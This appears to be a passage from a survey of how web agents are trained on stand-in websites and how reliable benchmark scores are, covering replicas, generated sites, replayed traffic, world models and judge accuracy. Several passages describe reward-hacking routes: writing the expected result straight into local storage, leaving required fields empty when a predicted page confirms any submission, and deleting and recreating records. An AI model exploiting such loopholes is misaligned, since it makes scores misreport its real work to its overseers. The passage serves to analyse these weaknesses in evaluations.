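Recorded pages offer a partial solution. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*RMSWeb*, 2026) had GPT-5.1 complete tasks on live websites and picked out about 4,500 steps at which other attempts had gone wrong. During training, a smaller model proposes actions for each saved page, and a program scores them by how closely they match the action from the successful attempt. The browser never carries out the proposed actions, so a proposed click on "Pay" would not make a payment. On three live benchmarks, this training raised the 8B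 model's scores by 2.4 to 7.0 points over imitation alone. The method is closer to imitation than OpenWebRL is, since the reward depends on matching a recorded action. The agent also never sees the results of its own actions during this training.

The agent can see those results safely only in an environment that can undo them. Sakib's simulator contains made-up customers and orders, and the agent practises issuing refunds, cancelling orders and changing addresses. A program compares the final records with the correct ones field by field. The simulator can also apply a change and then report a timeout, as in the payment example. Sakib left this fault out of training and used it only to test whether agents could handle an unfamiliar kind of failure.

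## How are stand-ins for live websites built, and what does each kind leave out?

Sakib's agent calls tools and never sees a web page. To practise a whole purchase, from the search box to the confirmation, an agent needs something that looks and responds like a website. Researchers mainly build these stand-ins by programming copies by hand, having coding agents write the sites, replaying recorded traffic, or training a model to predict the pages. The choice affects how many sites they can build, how reliably they can check whether the agent succeeded, and which parts of a live website the agent never encounters.

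### Copies built by hand

Garg and colleagues built their 11 replicas with React and Next.js. Many commercial sites use the same tools, so the replicas' code is closer to a live website's than the simple HTML of older benchmarks is. The replicas include Omnizon (for Amazon), Staynb (Airbnb) and UDriver (Uber).

These replicas keep carts and orders in the browser's local storage, a small store on the user's own machine that web pages can write to, rather than in a database on a server as a real shop does. The records survive a page refresh, and every tab can read them. Each browser has its own copy, so parallel attempts can't interfere with one another as they can on a shared server. But the agent is always the only customer, so nobody else can, for example, book the last room while it reads the reviews.

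One task is to book the place in London where the user last stayed, for 12 to 14 December, and send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier stay. When the agent finishes, a program lists the changes in local storage and compares them with the required values. The attempt scores 1 if every required value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. Exact matching works well for the dates and the property, but less well for free text such as the message, which the agent could word correctly in many ways. For tasks that require information, a judge model compares the agent's answer with a written list of criteria. If a task requires both a change and an answer, the attempt has to pass both checks.

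Local storage also creates a loophole. If researchers give an agent low-level control of the browser, including the ability to run its own code on a page, the agent could in principle write the expected booking straight into local storage without using the site. An agent that can only click and type can't do this.

Besides adding delays and errors, researchers can change the prices on the ride-hailing site or hide the labels that help screen readers and text-based agents identify buttons. But someone has to program every variation and every new site, which limits the collection's size. It has 112 tasks, compared with 292,092 in WebGym. Garg and colleagues intended the replicas for training as well as testing, but their experiments only tested existing models. In April 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of the tasks.

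### Sites and tasks written by coding agents

An expert can take hours to write a single task by hand, with its starting data and checking program, so Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, had coding agents do the work. They built 32,112 tasks in 94 web applications and 16 desktop programs to train computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs as well as browsers. They chose which applications to imitate using a US government database of occupations and Anthropic's data on how people use AI at work.

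Three agents build each web application. A planning agent researches the real product, studies screenshots and writes a detailed specification. A developer agent then writes the application, and a testing agent tries every button and field in a browser and reports anything that doesn't match the specification. The developer agent fixes these faults, and the developer and testing agents repeat the process until the testing agent finds no more.

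Outside programs can read, replace or reset each application's data, so the same email application can open with an empty inbox, a few messages about a deadline or a large backlog. Each version supports different tasks. Every attempt has its own copy of the data, as in the hand-built replicas.

A task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a program that scores the result. Wang and colleagues divide the work of making one between two agents:

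1. The Generator reads the instruction and writes two scripts. One creates the starting state and the other creates the finished state, in which someone has done the task correctly.
2. The Discriminator writes the scoring program. It sees the instruction and the two states, but not the Generator's scripts.
3. A third agent, the Orchestrator, runs the scoring program on both states. If the program doesn't tell them apart, the Orchestrator sends the other two agents back for another round.

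Suppose the instruction is to label every unread invoice "To pay", and the script that produces the finished state also marks the invoices as read. If the same agent wrote the scoring program, it might require the invoices to be marked as read and reject a correct attempt that left them unread. A separate agent that hasn't seen the script is more likely to check only what the instruction asks for, though it could still copy the extra requirement from the finished state.

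Comparing two states can't catch every bad scoring program. A program that only checks that every invoice has the label would reject the starting state and accept the finished one, but it would also accept an attempt that labelled every message in the inbox. Wang and colleagues therefore also collect several language-model ratings of each task, looking for problems such as unclear wording and exploitable scoring. They then have a strong model attempt the task to confirm that it is solvable and that the score reflects success.

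The model first learned to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then trained with reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks, using group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). This method is related to GRPO, but it limits how far an update can change the probability of a whole attempt instead of each word. The main test was OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

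| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | OSWorld-Verified, after | WebArena, before | WebArena, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.5 | 62.1 | 40.8 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 62.2 | 72.6 | 54.0 | 56.0 |

The smaller model's desktop gain seems to come from reinforcement learning, since the model scored only about 53% after imitation learning. However, the gain can't be credited to the stand-in websites alone, because the training tasks also covered desktop programs, and the model improved most on spreadsheets, code editing and tasks that span several programs. WebArena is a better test of the stand-in websites, because its sites were not among the 94 web applications. The gains there were only 2.0 and 3.7 points. WebArena's sites are also scripted, so neither benchmark measures how well the agents would do on live websites.

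The smaller model reached a higher peak on OSWorld-Verified with each increase in training tasks, from 1,400 to 3,000 to 12,000. The evidence on the number of applications is less clear and comes from imitation learning, because repeating the reinforcement learning would have taken too many resources. Spreading 3,000 recorded attempts over 80 applications instead of 10 improved results modestly, and doubling the attempts to 6,000 across the 80 applications improved them much more. Wang and colleagues conclude that more attempts can't substitute for more applications, but they didn't test this by training a model on 6,000 attempts from only 10 applications.

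During reinforcement learning, the smaller agent also began to combine several actions in one step. Its average rose from about one action per step to between 1.4 and 1.9, which shortened its attempts by 33% to 45%. It combined predictable sequences, such as opening the File menu, choosing Export and then choosing PDF, but acted one step at a time when it needed to see the result first. But the imitation sites don't reproduce network delays or rare server errors, so an agent may learn to combine actions that a live website would interrupt.

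The sites also leave out login procedures, connections to other companies' services, and limits on how often a visitor can load pages. The scoring programs check only the final state, so an agent that deletes a customer's record and then recreates it with the correct address can earn the same reward as one that edited the address.

### How to replay a website from recorded traffic

Coding agents can imitate a site's layout and functions, but not its millions of real pages. A recording captures some of those pages exactly. To open a page, a browser sends many requests for text, images, scripts and data. Kar and colleagues at Apple store each request with the site's response. During training, their software intercepts the agent's requests and returns the stored responses, so the browser never contacts the live website.

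The difficulty is that two visits rarely send identical requests. Suppose a search for boots includes these values:

- q = boots
- page = 1
- time = 09:15:02
- session = a81f

The next visit repeats the search with a new time and a new session code. If the software looks for an exact match, it finds nothing and the results page doesn't load. Someone could write rules for each site about which values to ignore, but this would take too long for thousands of sites. Kar and colleagues automated the process:

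1. **Record.** A 32-billion-parameter model attempts a task on the live website while the software saves all traffic.
2. **Replay.** The software plays the session back and notes every request that has no exact match in the recording.
3. **Compare.** It pairs each unmatched request with the most similar stored one and lists the values that differ. In the example, these are the time and the session code.
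4. **Write rules.** From these lists, it generates rules for that site that remove the changing values before the lookup. It also creates made-up responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as those that report visitor statistics.
5. **Test.** It disconnects the network and replays the site using only stored responses. The recording goes into the training set only if the agent can complete the task this way.

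A rule shortens each request to a key, and the software returns the response stored under that key. If the rule removes too little, a harmless difference from the recorded request stops the page from loading. If it removes too much, different requests get the same key. For instance, a rule that dropped the page number would return the first page of results whenever the agent asked for the second. The final test would reveal this error only if the task needed the second page. When no key matches exactly, the software tries looser matches, which makes replay more reliable but could return the wrong response because different requests may be treated as the same.

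This method produced 15,600 recorded sites with tasks. They show real layouts, text and interactive features, but only as they were on the day of recording. As with the 2017 recordings, an agent that leaves the recorded route may need responses that the software never stored, such as search results for sandals when the recording contains only a search for boots.

Recordings are also better suited to tasks that look something up than to tasks that change something, such as an account's saved recipes. A recording can return the live recipe site's response to a click on the heart, but it has no server to update the list of saved recipes. It can show the new list only if the recorded session also saved that recipe and then opened the list. There is also no database to check, so OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the attempts.

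The final test also biases the training set, because it keeps only tasks that the 32-billion-parameter model can complete. An agent might learn most from some of the tasks that are too hard for that model.

### Thousands of invented websites

Kar and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude Code write synthetic websites to cover tasks that change something on a site. They first had the 32-billion-parameter model attempt the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. GPT-5.2 then examined the screenshots and listed 19,721 specific skills that the tasks required, such as opening a dropdown menu. The team sorted these skills into 144 groups.

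For each site, Claude Code received a skill, a subject such as banking or zoology, and a visual style. Without assigned subjects and styles, the sites had looked much alike. Claude Code wrote the pages, took screenshots to find faults, and fixed those faults until the site worked. It also wrote at least ten tasks for each site. In one, the agent has to change a motocross rider's number from 42 to 77 and rename the team.

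The training set has 2,560 of these sites with 44,227 tasks. Like the replicas built by Garg and colleagues, the sites store their data in the browser, so an agent can fill a cart or edit a profile and see the result. The same judge scores the agent's attempts, even though the stored data would allow an exact check for many tasks.

The pages respond in 0.05 to 0.15 seconds per action, compared with about 1.5 seconds before. This made reinforcement learning 30% to 40% faster overall. Because the pages respond so quickly, the agent gets no practice at waiting for slow ones.

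Kar and colleagues compared the two kinds of environment using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. The tests used live websites and included WebTailBench, a benchmark of less common web tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training environment | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.6 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Recorded sites | 35.3 | 30.2 | 35.8 |
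| Synthetic websites | 39.2 | 33.5 | 34.2 |

Agents trained on synthetic websites scored 3.9 points higher on Online-Mind2Web than agents trained on recordings, a difference of about 12 of its 300 tasks. They may have had an advantage there, because the skills the synthetic sites were built to train came from that benchmark's tasks. But they also scored higher on WebTailBench, which wasn't used to choose the skills. Agents trained on recordings led on DeepShop by only 1.6 points, about two tasks in 150, and the score for synthetic websites varied by about that much from run to run. That difference is too small to show that real product pages help with shopping, though it would make sense if they did. Mixing recorded and synthetic sites in different proportions didn't improve the results.

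The gains over the original model come only partly from these environments. Before reinforcement learning, the agent learned to imitate successful attempts by the 32-billion-parameter model on live websites, so it had already trained on many real pages. Reinforcement learning still improved on imitation alone at all three model sizes tested. Together, the two stages raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 13.3% to 24.1% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 23.2% to 35.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

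Training also helped the agent benefit from longer attempts. When the limit rose from 15 steps to 30, the trained 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose from 32.6% to 39.2%, while the original model's barely changed. The trained model was hardly better than the original at locating items on a screen (55.3% against 54.7% on the hardest of three tests), so the improvement came mainly from choosing better actions.

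Kar and colleagues also report that the trained model solved 68.8% of Online-Mind2Web tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 54.4% for the original. This shows that the agent can sometimes solve many more tasks, but a user would still need a way to pick out the successful attempt.

On 250 synthetic websites that the team kept out of training, the success rate rose from 56.9% to 70.6%, a gain of 13.7 points. The average gain on the three live benchmarks was somewhat smaller, at 10.8 points, and the imitation stage makes it impossible to say how much of that gain carried over from the synthetic websites.

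### Training on predicted pages

A world model could in principle respond to any action on any page, including routes that nobody recorded or programmed. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with reinforcement learning on pages generated by such a model. Their agent reads accessibility trees, so the world model only has to predict text.

The method has seven steps:

1. **Collect examples.** Recorded attempts supply a page o_t, the action a_t and the page that followed, o_{t+1}.
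2. **Describe the change.** Most actions alter only a small part of the page, so a model could score well by copying the old page. A large language model therefore writes a description Δ_t of what changed, along with its reasoning r_t.
3. **Train the world model.** OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b learns to produce the reasoning and the description when it sees only the page and the action. Training minimises the sum of −log p(r_t, Δ_t | o_t, a_t) over all examples.
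4. **Imagine an attempt.** The agent starts on a recorded page and chooses an action. The world model predicts the change and applies it, which gives the next page. The agent acts on that page, and so on for at most five steps.
5. **Score it.** A model judges whether the imagined attempt completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
6. **Mix in real attempts.** The software replaces half of the imagined attempts, chosen at random, with recorded successes from real websites.
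7. **Update the agent.** The agent learns from the scored attempts through GSPO.

In the last step, GSPO measures how far the agent has moved from the version that made attempt i with the ratio

s_i = (π_new(y_i) / π_old(y_i))^(1/L_i)

Here y_i is all the text the agent wrote during the attempt, and L_i is its length in tokens, the short pieces of text a model generates. The exponent turns the result into an average change per token, so long attempts don't produce extreme values. GSPO then applies the clipping rule to s_i.

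The five-step limit would make it hard to practise the later stages of a long task, so some imagined attempts start partway through a recorded attempt. For example, an agent might begin with the right product already open and have to choose the size and add it to the cart.

The starting agent, NNetNav, was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained by imitation. The table gives success rates as percentages. The third column is a simple average over 13 of WebVoyager's 15 live websites.

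| Agent | Allrecipes only | 13 live websites | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, the starting agent | 28.9 | 28.5 | 15.8 |
| WebRL | 32.6 | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| Trained with an unspecialised world model | not reported | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| Trained with the specialised world model | 38.7 | 35.4 | 31.0 |

The agent gained about seven points on live websites without visiting them during this stage. That gain depended on the world model. When Ding and colleagues used GPT-oss-120b with only its general knowledge of how websites work, without training it on page changes, the agent's score on live websites barely changed (third row).

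The change in success rate also varied widely between sites, rising from 24.5% to 43.8% on Amazon but falling from 14.1% to 11.2% on GitHub. Ding and colleagues left out tasks on two sites they could no longer reach, Booking.com and Google Flights. Both are travel sites, where prices and availability change constantly, so the average may overstate how well all the agents perform.

Agents trained only on imagined attempts did worse than the agent that had learned by imitation alone. Replacing about 40% of the imagined attempts with recorded successes greatly improved the results, and adding more recorded successes made little further difference. The final result therefore depends on real demonstrations as well as practice with predicted pages. However, extra imitation probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the starting agent had already imitated attempts from the same collection.

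### How prediction errors accumulate

The world model bases each prediction on its previous one. Suppose the agent filters a shop for boots in size 42, and the model predicts a $35 pair that the real shop doesn't sell. If the agent adds this pair to the cart, the model has to predict a cart that contains it, and the checkout page then shows a total of $35. A judge may well accept the purchase because each page is consistent with the one before.

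Ding and colleagues measured the accuracy of single predictions. When an action changed only part of a page, the predicted change matched the real one 97% of the time. About 36% of actions opened a substantially different page, and GPT-5 judged 12% of the predictions for those pages completely wrong.

If the 3% of mismatches on partial changes are also serious errors, the average error rate per step is

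0.64 × 0.03 + 0.36 × 0.12 = 0.062

If errors are independent, the probability that an imagined attempt of n steps has no serious errors is 0.938^n. This is 73% for five steps and 41% for 14 steps, the average length of an OpenWebRL attempt early in reinforcement learning. The five-step limit therefore avoids a lot of misleading practice. In the experiments, agents did best when imagined attempts were four or five steps long. Shorter attempts ended before the agent could complete enough of a task, and longer ones contained too many errors.

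The calculation is probably too optimistic for long attempts. The world model learned from real pages, so after a mistake it has to continue from a page unlike those in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Some errors do no harm, though, such as a wrong headline in a part of the page the agent never uses.

The world model's most important errors are those the agent can exploit. If the world model tends to show a confirmation after any click on "Submit", even when a required field is empty, the agent can learn to leave fields empty. More careful judging wouldn't fix this, because the judge is given the same predicted confirmation.

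### From predicted pages to a real browser

*ADVSIM2REAL* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tasks on predicted pages and in a real browser. The paper is mainly about protecting agents from malicious instructions on web pages, but the browser test involved no attacks. It used 150 form-filling tasks, such as finding the cheapest product that meets several conditions and entering its details. Each form has fields that the agent must not change and buttons it must not press.

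Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter agent in a world model, with no imitation stage. A second model wrote new practice tasks and earned the highest reward for tasks the agent solved about half the time. After three rounds, the researchers turned the starting pages of the 150 test tasks into HTML and ran them in the Chromium browser, where a program could check the submitted form exactly. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three test runs.

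| Pages and method of scoring | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pages, judge model | 74.9 | 79.3 |
| Real browser, same judge model | 31.1 | 49.8 |
| Real browser, checking program | 25.6 | 44.4 |

The world model inflated the untrained agent's success rate, which the same judge scored 44 points higher on predicted pages than in the browser. This was partly because the world model accepted badly formed commands, such as those with missing details, that the browser rejected. The untrained agent issued at least one such command in 132 of 450 browser attempts. The world model also sometimes displayed values the agent had never entered.

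Training nevertheless produced a much larger gain in the browser than on predicted pages. Attempts with a rejected command fell to 67, which may account for some of this gain. The agent also filled in 73% of the required fields correctly, up from 53%. Even in its worst test run, the trained agent completed 59 of 150 tasks, compared with 40 in the untrained agent's best run. But all three test runs used the same trained agent, so they don't show how much the result would vary from one training run to another.

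A score on predicted pages can be a poor guide to an agent's ability, even when practice on them is useful. The predicted scores suggested a gain of only 4.4 points, while the checking program measured 18.9. The test covers only part of the move to live websites, because the browser pages were simple forms containing all the necessary information. The agent didn't have to find a page, dismiss a pop-up or cope with a server that failed to respond.

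### What companies do

Companies also train agents on stand-ins, although they publish less about the results. According to Europa Press' *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (2026), Google has built a realistic, sealed-off internet where it tests its agents and trains them to use the web without risk to the real world.

Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* describes how the company trains agents in controlled copies of web workflows, which it calls gyms. Like other researchers, the lab wants to avoid website redesigns and serious mistakes during training. It looks for gyms with realistic page code, varied data, reliable resets and correct verifiers. It also warns against buttons that do nothing, because the agent then learns a single route that always works.

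Amazon AGI Lab emphasizes the choice of tasks. "Buy a shirt" is too vague, while "buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt in size M" makes the agent search, filter, compare prices across several pages and check the details. The lab trains mostly on tasks the agent currently solves about 30% to 70% of the time, and adjusts the selection as the agent improves. It gives no success rates for its gym-trained agents on live websites.

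## How well do test scores show what an agent can do on the live web?

A success rate on live websites depends on both the agent and how researchers ran the test. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, sites block it on 20, and it completes 60 of the other 80. Its score is 60% (60/100) if the researchers count blocked tasks as failures, and 75% (60/80) if they drop those tasks.

The 60% figure estimates how often the agent would complete the task for a user with the same browser and connection. The 75% figure estimates how well the agent handles sites it can reach, but only if the blocked tasks were about as hard as the rest. With access to every site, the agent could have scored anywhere from 60% to 80%.

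Dropping tasks can also make comparisons between agents unfair. Longer attempts are more likely to run into a bot check, so if researchers drop each blocked attempt, they score an agent that loads many pages mainly on its shorter tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues avoid this by giving every agent the same reduced list. They cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 by removing outdated tasks and those no agent could complete from their network. One of their agents scored 60.3% on the full list and 69.2% on the reduced one. The judge model had marked 17 of the 107 removed tasks as completed by this agent, so either the judge was wrong or some of those tasks were possible.

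### One model, several scores

A model also needs software that turns pages into input and the model's output into clicks. Princeton University's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, lists GPT-5 twice, once with a program called SeeAct and once with Browser-Use, which appears to be another such program. The table shows this and other cases in which one model got two different scores.

| What changed | Model | Benchmark | Scores |
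|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary browser, then hosted browser | Base model of Pandya and colleagues | WebVoyager | 50.9%, 66.5% |
| Ordinary browser, then hosted browser | The same | Online-Mind2Web | 29.5%, 40.5% |
| Limit of 30 steps, then 100 | Gemini 3 Flash, cited by Yang and colleagues | WebVoyager | 74.4%, 85.6% |
| Limit of 30 steps, then 100 | The same | Online-Mind2Web | 34.8%, 44.8% |
| Browser-Use, then SeeAct | GPT-5 | Online-Mind2Web | 32.0%, 42.3% |

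Pandya and colleagues used a hosted browser, which runs on a service provider's machines, because many sites block or slow down visitors from data centres and the service removes much of this interference. Their base model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, had the same weights with and without the service, so the 15.6-point difference on WebVoyager isn't a difference in skill. That difference is about three times the gain from their training, which was roughly five points with either browser. On Online-Mind2Web, the training gain was 7.7 points without the service and 2.9 with it.

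A score is more useful when it comes from conditions like the user's, and websites may block an agent less often when someone runs it in their own browser than when a research group tests it. Pham-Dinh and colleagues saw bot checks increase with the number of requests, so on Online-Mind2Web they ran one attempt at a time on each site and waited two minutes between attempts.

A higher step limit gives an agent time to recover from a mistake, but the benefit varies. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit for their 8-billion-parameter agent from 30 steps to 50, its score rose by 2.7 points on Online-Mind2Web and fell by two points on DeepShop. Extra steps also take time and money, so a score from 100 steps can't fairly be compared with one from 30.

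Retries can raise a score even more. Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent completed 68.4% of tasks on average in a single attempt, and over 90% at least once in four attempts. *Emergence WebVoyager* allows a retry only if something outside the agent, such as a CAPTCHA or a site outage, clearly caused the failure.

Scores also depend on when and where the test is run. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates that have now passed, and researchers move them forward by different amounts. A later date can take more clicks to reach in a booking calendar. Visitors in the European Union may have to dismiss a cookie banner that visitors in the United States don't see, and the sports site ESPN shows or hides whole sports depending on the visitor's location. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark that also runs on live websites, recommends publishing the test date with every score.

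### Small decisions that raise a score

Some developers have also changed the tasks or the grading. According to *Emergence WebVoyager*, Browser Use's developers left out 55 WebVoyager tasks they considered impossible, although many were only difficult. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier. One task asked for a cookie recipe with a five-star rating, which can take several pages of results to find, and they lowered the requirement to 4.5 stars.

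The Browser Use developers also had people check the attempts that their judge model failed or couldn't decide, but not those it passed. This can only raise the score. For example, if an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and the judge is wrong about one in ten successes and one in ten failures, it passes 54 successes and four failures, for a score of 58%. Rechecking only the attempts that the judge failed restores the six missing successes but leaves the four false ones, which raises the score to 64%, above the actual 60%.

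*Emergence WebVoyager* tested OpenAI's Operator, a web agent released in January 2025, under stricter rules. Each instruction names the site to use, the dates in tasks update automatically, and two people review every attempt. Operator completed 68.6% of the 535 tasks, while OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. The new rules can't explain the whole difference, because the revised benchmark also replaces some easy tasks with harder ones. Operator's success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website.

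### Why WebVoyager flattered agents

By early 2025, several developers had reported scores of nearly 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was too easy. It covers only 15 sites, and a language model wrote many of its tasks. To test this, they built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks without using the sites' own search boxes, menus or filters. *Emergence WebVoyager* also reports that about 15% of the tasks ask for well-known facts, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which a model may remember without visiting any site.

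Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web as a replacement. They checked 650 human-written tasks from Mind2Web and combined some of those that still worked with rewritten and new tasks to make a set of 300. People need at most five steps for the 83 easy tasks, six to ten for the 143 medium ones, and at least 11 for the 74 hard ones. The simple Google agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks, but only about 3% of the hard ones.

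Xue and colleagues then tested six agents, told them not to use Google Search, and had at least two people grade every attempt. The table gives success rates according to these graders and to two versions of the judge model that Xue and colleagues developed, one using GPT-4o and the other o4-mini.

| Agent | People | GPT-4o judge | o4-mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
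| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Browser Use had reported 89% on WebVoyager but scored 30.0% on the new tasks, no better than SeeAct, an agent released in early 2024. This is strong evidence that WebVoyager scores had exaggerated the progress of web agents. The 59-point drop isn't an exact measure of the exaggeration, because the new tasks were harder, people graded the results, and Browser Use was limited to 25 steps. Claude Computer Use 3.7 was allowed 50, so the comparison between agents isn't entirely even.

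The best agents were already good at short, easy tasks. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of them and Operator completed 83.1%. The average success rate across all six agents fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Most of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

### How accurate is the judge?

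Xue and colleagues' judge, using o4-mini, matched human judgments on 85.7% of attempts. WebVoyager's original judging method matched them on only 78.7% with the same model, largely because it accepted answers that agents had made up.

A judge that agrees with people about 85% of the time can give a success rate that is off by less than 15 points, because false passes and false failures partly cancel out. *StructAgent* (2026) used a similar judge with a newer model and compared its decisions with people's on 150 attempts. The judge wrongly passed seven attempts and wrongly failed 14, so it was wrong 14% of the time but put the success rate only (14 − 7) / 150 = 4.7 points too low.

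The errors don't always cancel out so well. The GPT-4o judge was too generous to all six agents and the o4-mini judge was too strict, so Browser Use scored 14 points higher with the GPT-4o judge. Both judges scored the two strong agents well above the other four, but they were unreliable about small differences. People ranked Agent-E last, while the o4-mini judge ranked it fourth. The five-point gap between Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 grew to 11.

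A judging method's accuracy also depends on the tasks. *WebRetriever* (2026) tested several existing methods, including Xue and colleagues', on its own benchmark and found that they agreed with people only 55% to 81% of the time on average. Its own method agreed more than 90% of the time, though its developers probably designed it with those tasks in mind.

Some disagreements come from the judge's rules. If a task asks for the cheapest product, Xue and colleagues' judge normally requires the agent to sort by price, so an agent that finds the right product by reading the results can fail. If the task gives a range of $25 to $200 and the agent filters for $0 to $200, the attempt fails even if the agent picks a $100 product. The judge also ignores the final answer, so an agent that opens the right page but tells the user the wrong price could pass.

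### Where scores stand now

The highest published scores on Online-Mind2Web are above 90%. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 using only screenshots, compared with 70.9% for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. *Online Mind2Web*, a list of published results kept by the company Steel.dev, gives Browser Use's cloud agent 97.0% but notes that a different judge graded OpenAI's model.

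The research institute Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2 on December 2, 2026. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as a family of visual web agents with open weights and training data, and *MolmoWeb 2* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that it improved through reinforcement learning on live websites. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, scored 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web with GPT-6 Luna as the judge, compared with 70.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 65.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On WebVoyager, it scored 94.2% and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 95.4%. Both scores are close to the maximum, so that benchmark is of little use for comparing the two models.

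These results don't form a single ranking. Steel.dev lists an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5%, almost 25 points above the same model's score in Ai2's test. The software, judge, step limit and date could each account for part of the difference. The smallest MolmoWeb 2 model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 60.3%, while OpenWebRL's agent of the same size scored 67.0%. Different judges graded the two agents, so the scores don't show which is better.

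Chance matters too, even under identical conditions. If an agent has a true success rate p, its score on n tasks has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an agent's true success rate is 70%, its score on a 300-task test has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the score will usually fall within about five points of the true rate. MolmoWeb 2's 4.6-point lead over GLM-5.3-Flash amounts to 14 tasks and could be due to chance.

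The scores above 90% are still good evidence that the best agents can complete most lookup tasks on popular public sites. They don't show how well those agents would manage accounts or purchases, since none of the 300 tasks requires a login. Xue and colleagues also left out sites with strong bot protection when they built the benchmark, and many more sites block agents now.

### Do scores on copies predict live scores?

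Copies of websites avoid many of these problems because researchers can give every agent the same pages on any date. To test whether the results carry over, *WebHarbor* compared four agents' scores on WebVoyager with their scores on its copies of the same 15 sites. One of the four, Orchard-4B, is a small open web agent, and the others are general-purpose models.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference |
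|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |

All four agents did better on the copies than on the live sites, and they ranked in the same order on both. The matching order is encouraging but weak evidence that the copies show which agents will do better on the live web. Four agents can finish in 24 different orders, so two unrelated tests would agree by chance one time in 24. Even a crude test would also probably rank a 235-billion-parameter model above a 4-billion-parameter one from the same family.

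The copies are less useful for predicting live scores. The average difference between an agent's score on the copies and its live score is 10.85 points. Subtracting that from each score on the copies would predict 63.9% for GPT-5.1 on live sites, which is eight points too high, and 67.7% for Orchard-4B, which is more than six points too low. The copies also understate the differences between the top three agents, which score within four points of one another on the copies but are spread over 18 points on the live sites.

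The higher scores on copies may have causes besides changed content and blocked access. The two Qwen models' live scores are identical to those Yang and colleagues published in June 2026, so *WebHarbor* probably reused them. If so, blocked access explains less of the difference for those two models, because Yang and colleagues used a browser service that solves CAPTCHAs. The live and copied tests also cover the same sites but may not use all the same tasks.

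Tests on copies and on live sites can rank agents in opposite orders if they test different skills. *WebHarbor* has a separate test of 306 tasks on its copies, drawn from a collection in which about a third of the tasks require a login. On this test, OpenWebRL's 4-billion-parameter agent scored 29.1% after imitation but only 19.7% after reinforcement learning on live websites. The same reinforcement learning had raised its score on the live tasks of Online-Mind2Web from 47.0% to 67.0%. The drop on the copies may reflect a real weakness that live benchmarks miss because they consist mostly of lookup tasks.

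### When the verifier and the judge disagree

The strongest models now complete most of these 306 tasks. *WebHarbor* grades each attempt with a verifier and an agent judge, a model that can examine evidence for itself. It also tests each model both in a browser interface and in OpenCode, a coding agent with added browser tools.

| Model and software | Verifier | Agent judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, browser interface | 26.9% | 27.4% |
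| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 79.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, browser interface | 86.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 83.0% | 95.7% |

GPT-5.5's results show that the choice of software can greatly affect scores even when the sites never change. The verifier's scores for the older GPT-4.1 moved in the opposite direction, falling from 26.4% in the browser interface to 1.0% in OpenCode.

*WebHarbor* says GPT-6 Astra exceeds 95% under both measures, but only the judge's figures are that high. In the browser interface, the judge's figure is 8.7 points above the verifier's, a gap of about 27 tasks. The two agreed on 90.3% of attempts and disagreed on about 30. These figures imply that the judge passed roughly 28 attempts that the verifier failed, while the reverse happened only once or twice.

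When the verifier rejects an attempt that the judge accepts, the verifier may be too strict. It checks for particular facts in the answer, visits to the relevant pages and exact changes in the database, so it could reject a correct answer in unexpected wording or a valid route through the site that its author hadn't considered. Or the judge may be too lenient. In a long record of an attempt, it might miss an accidental change to the user's phone number, which the verifier would detect in the database.

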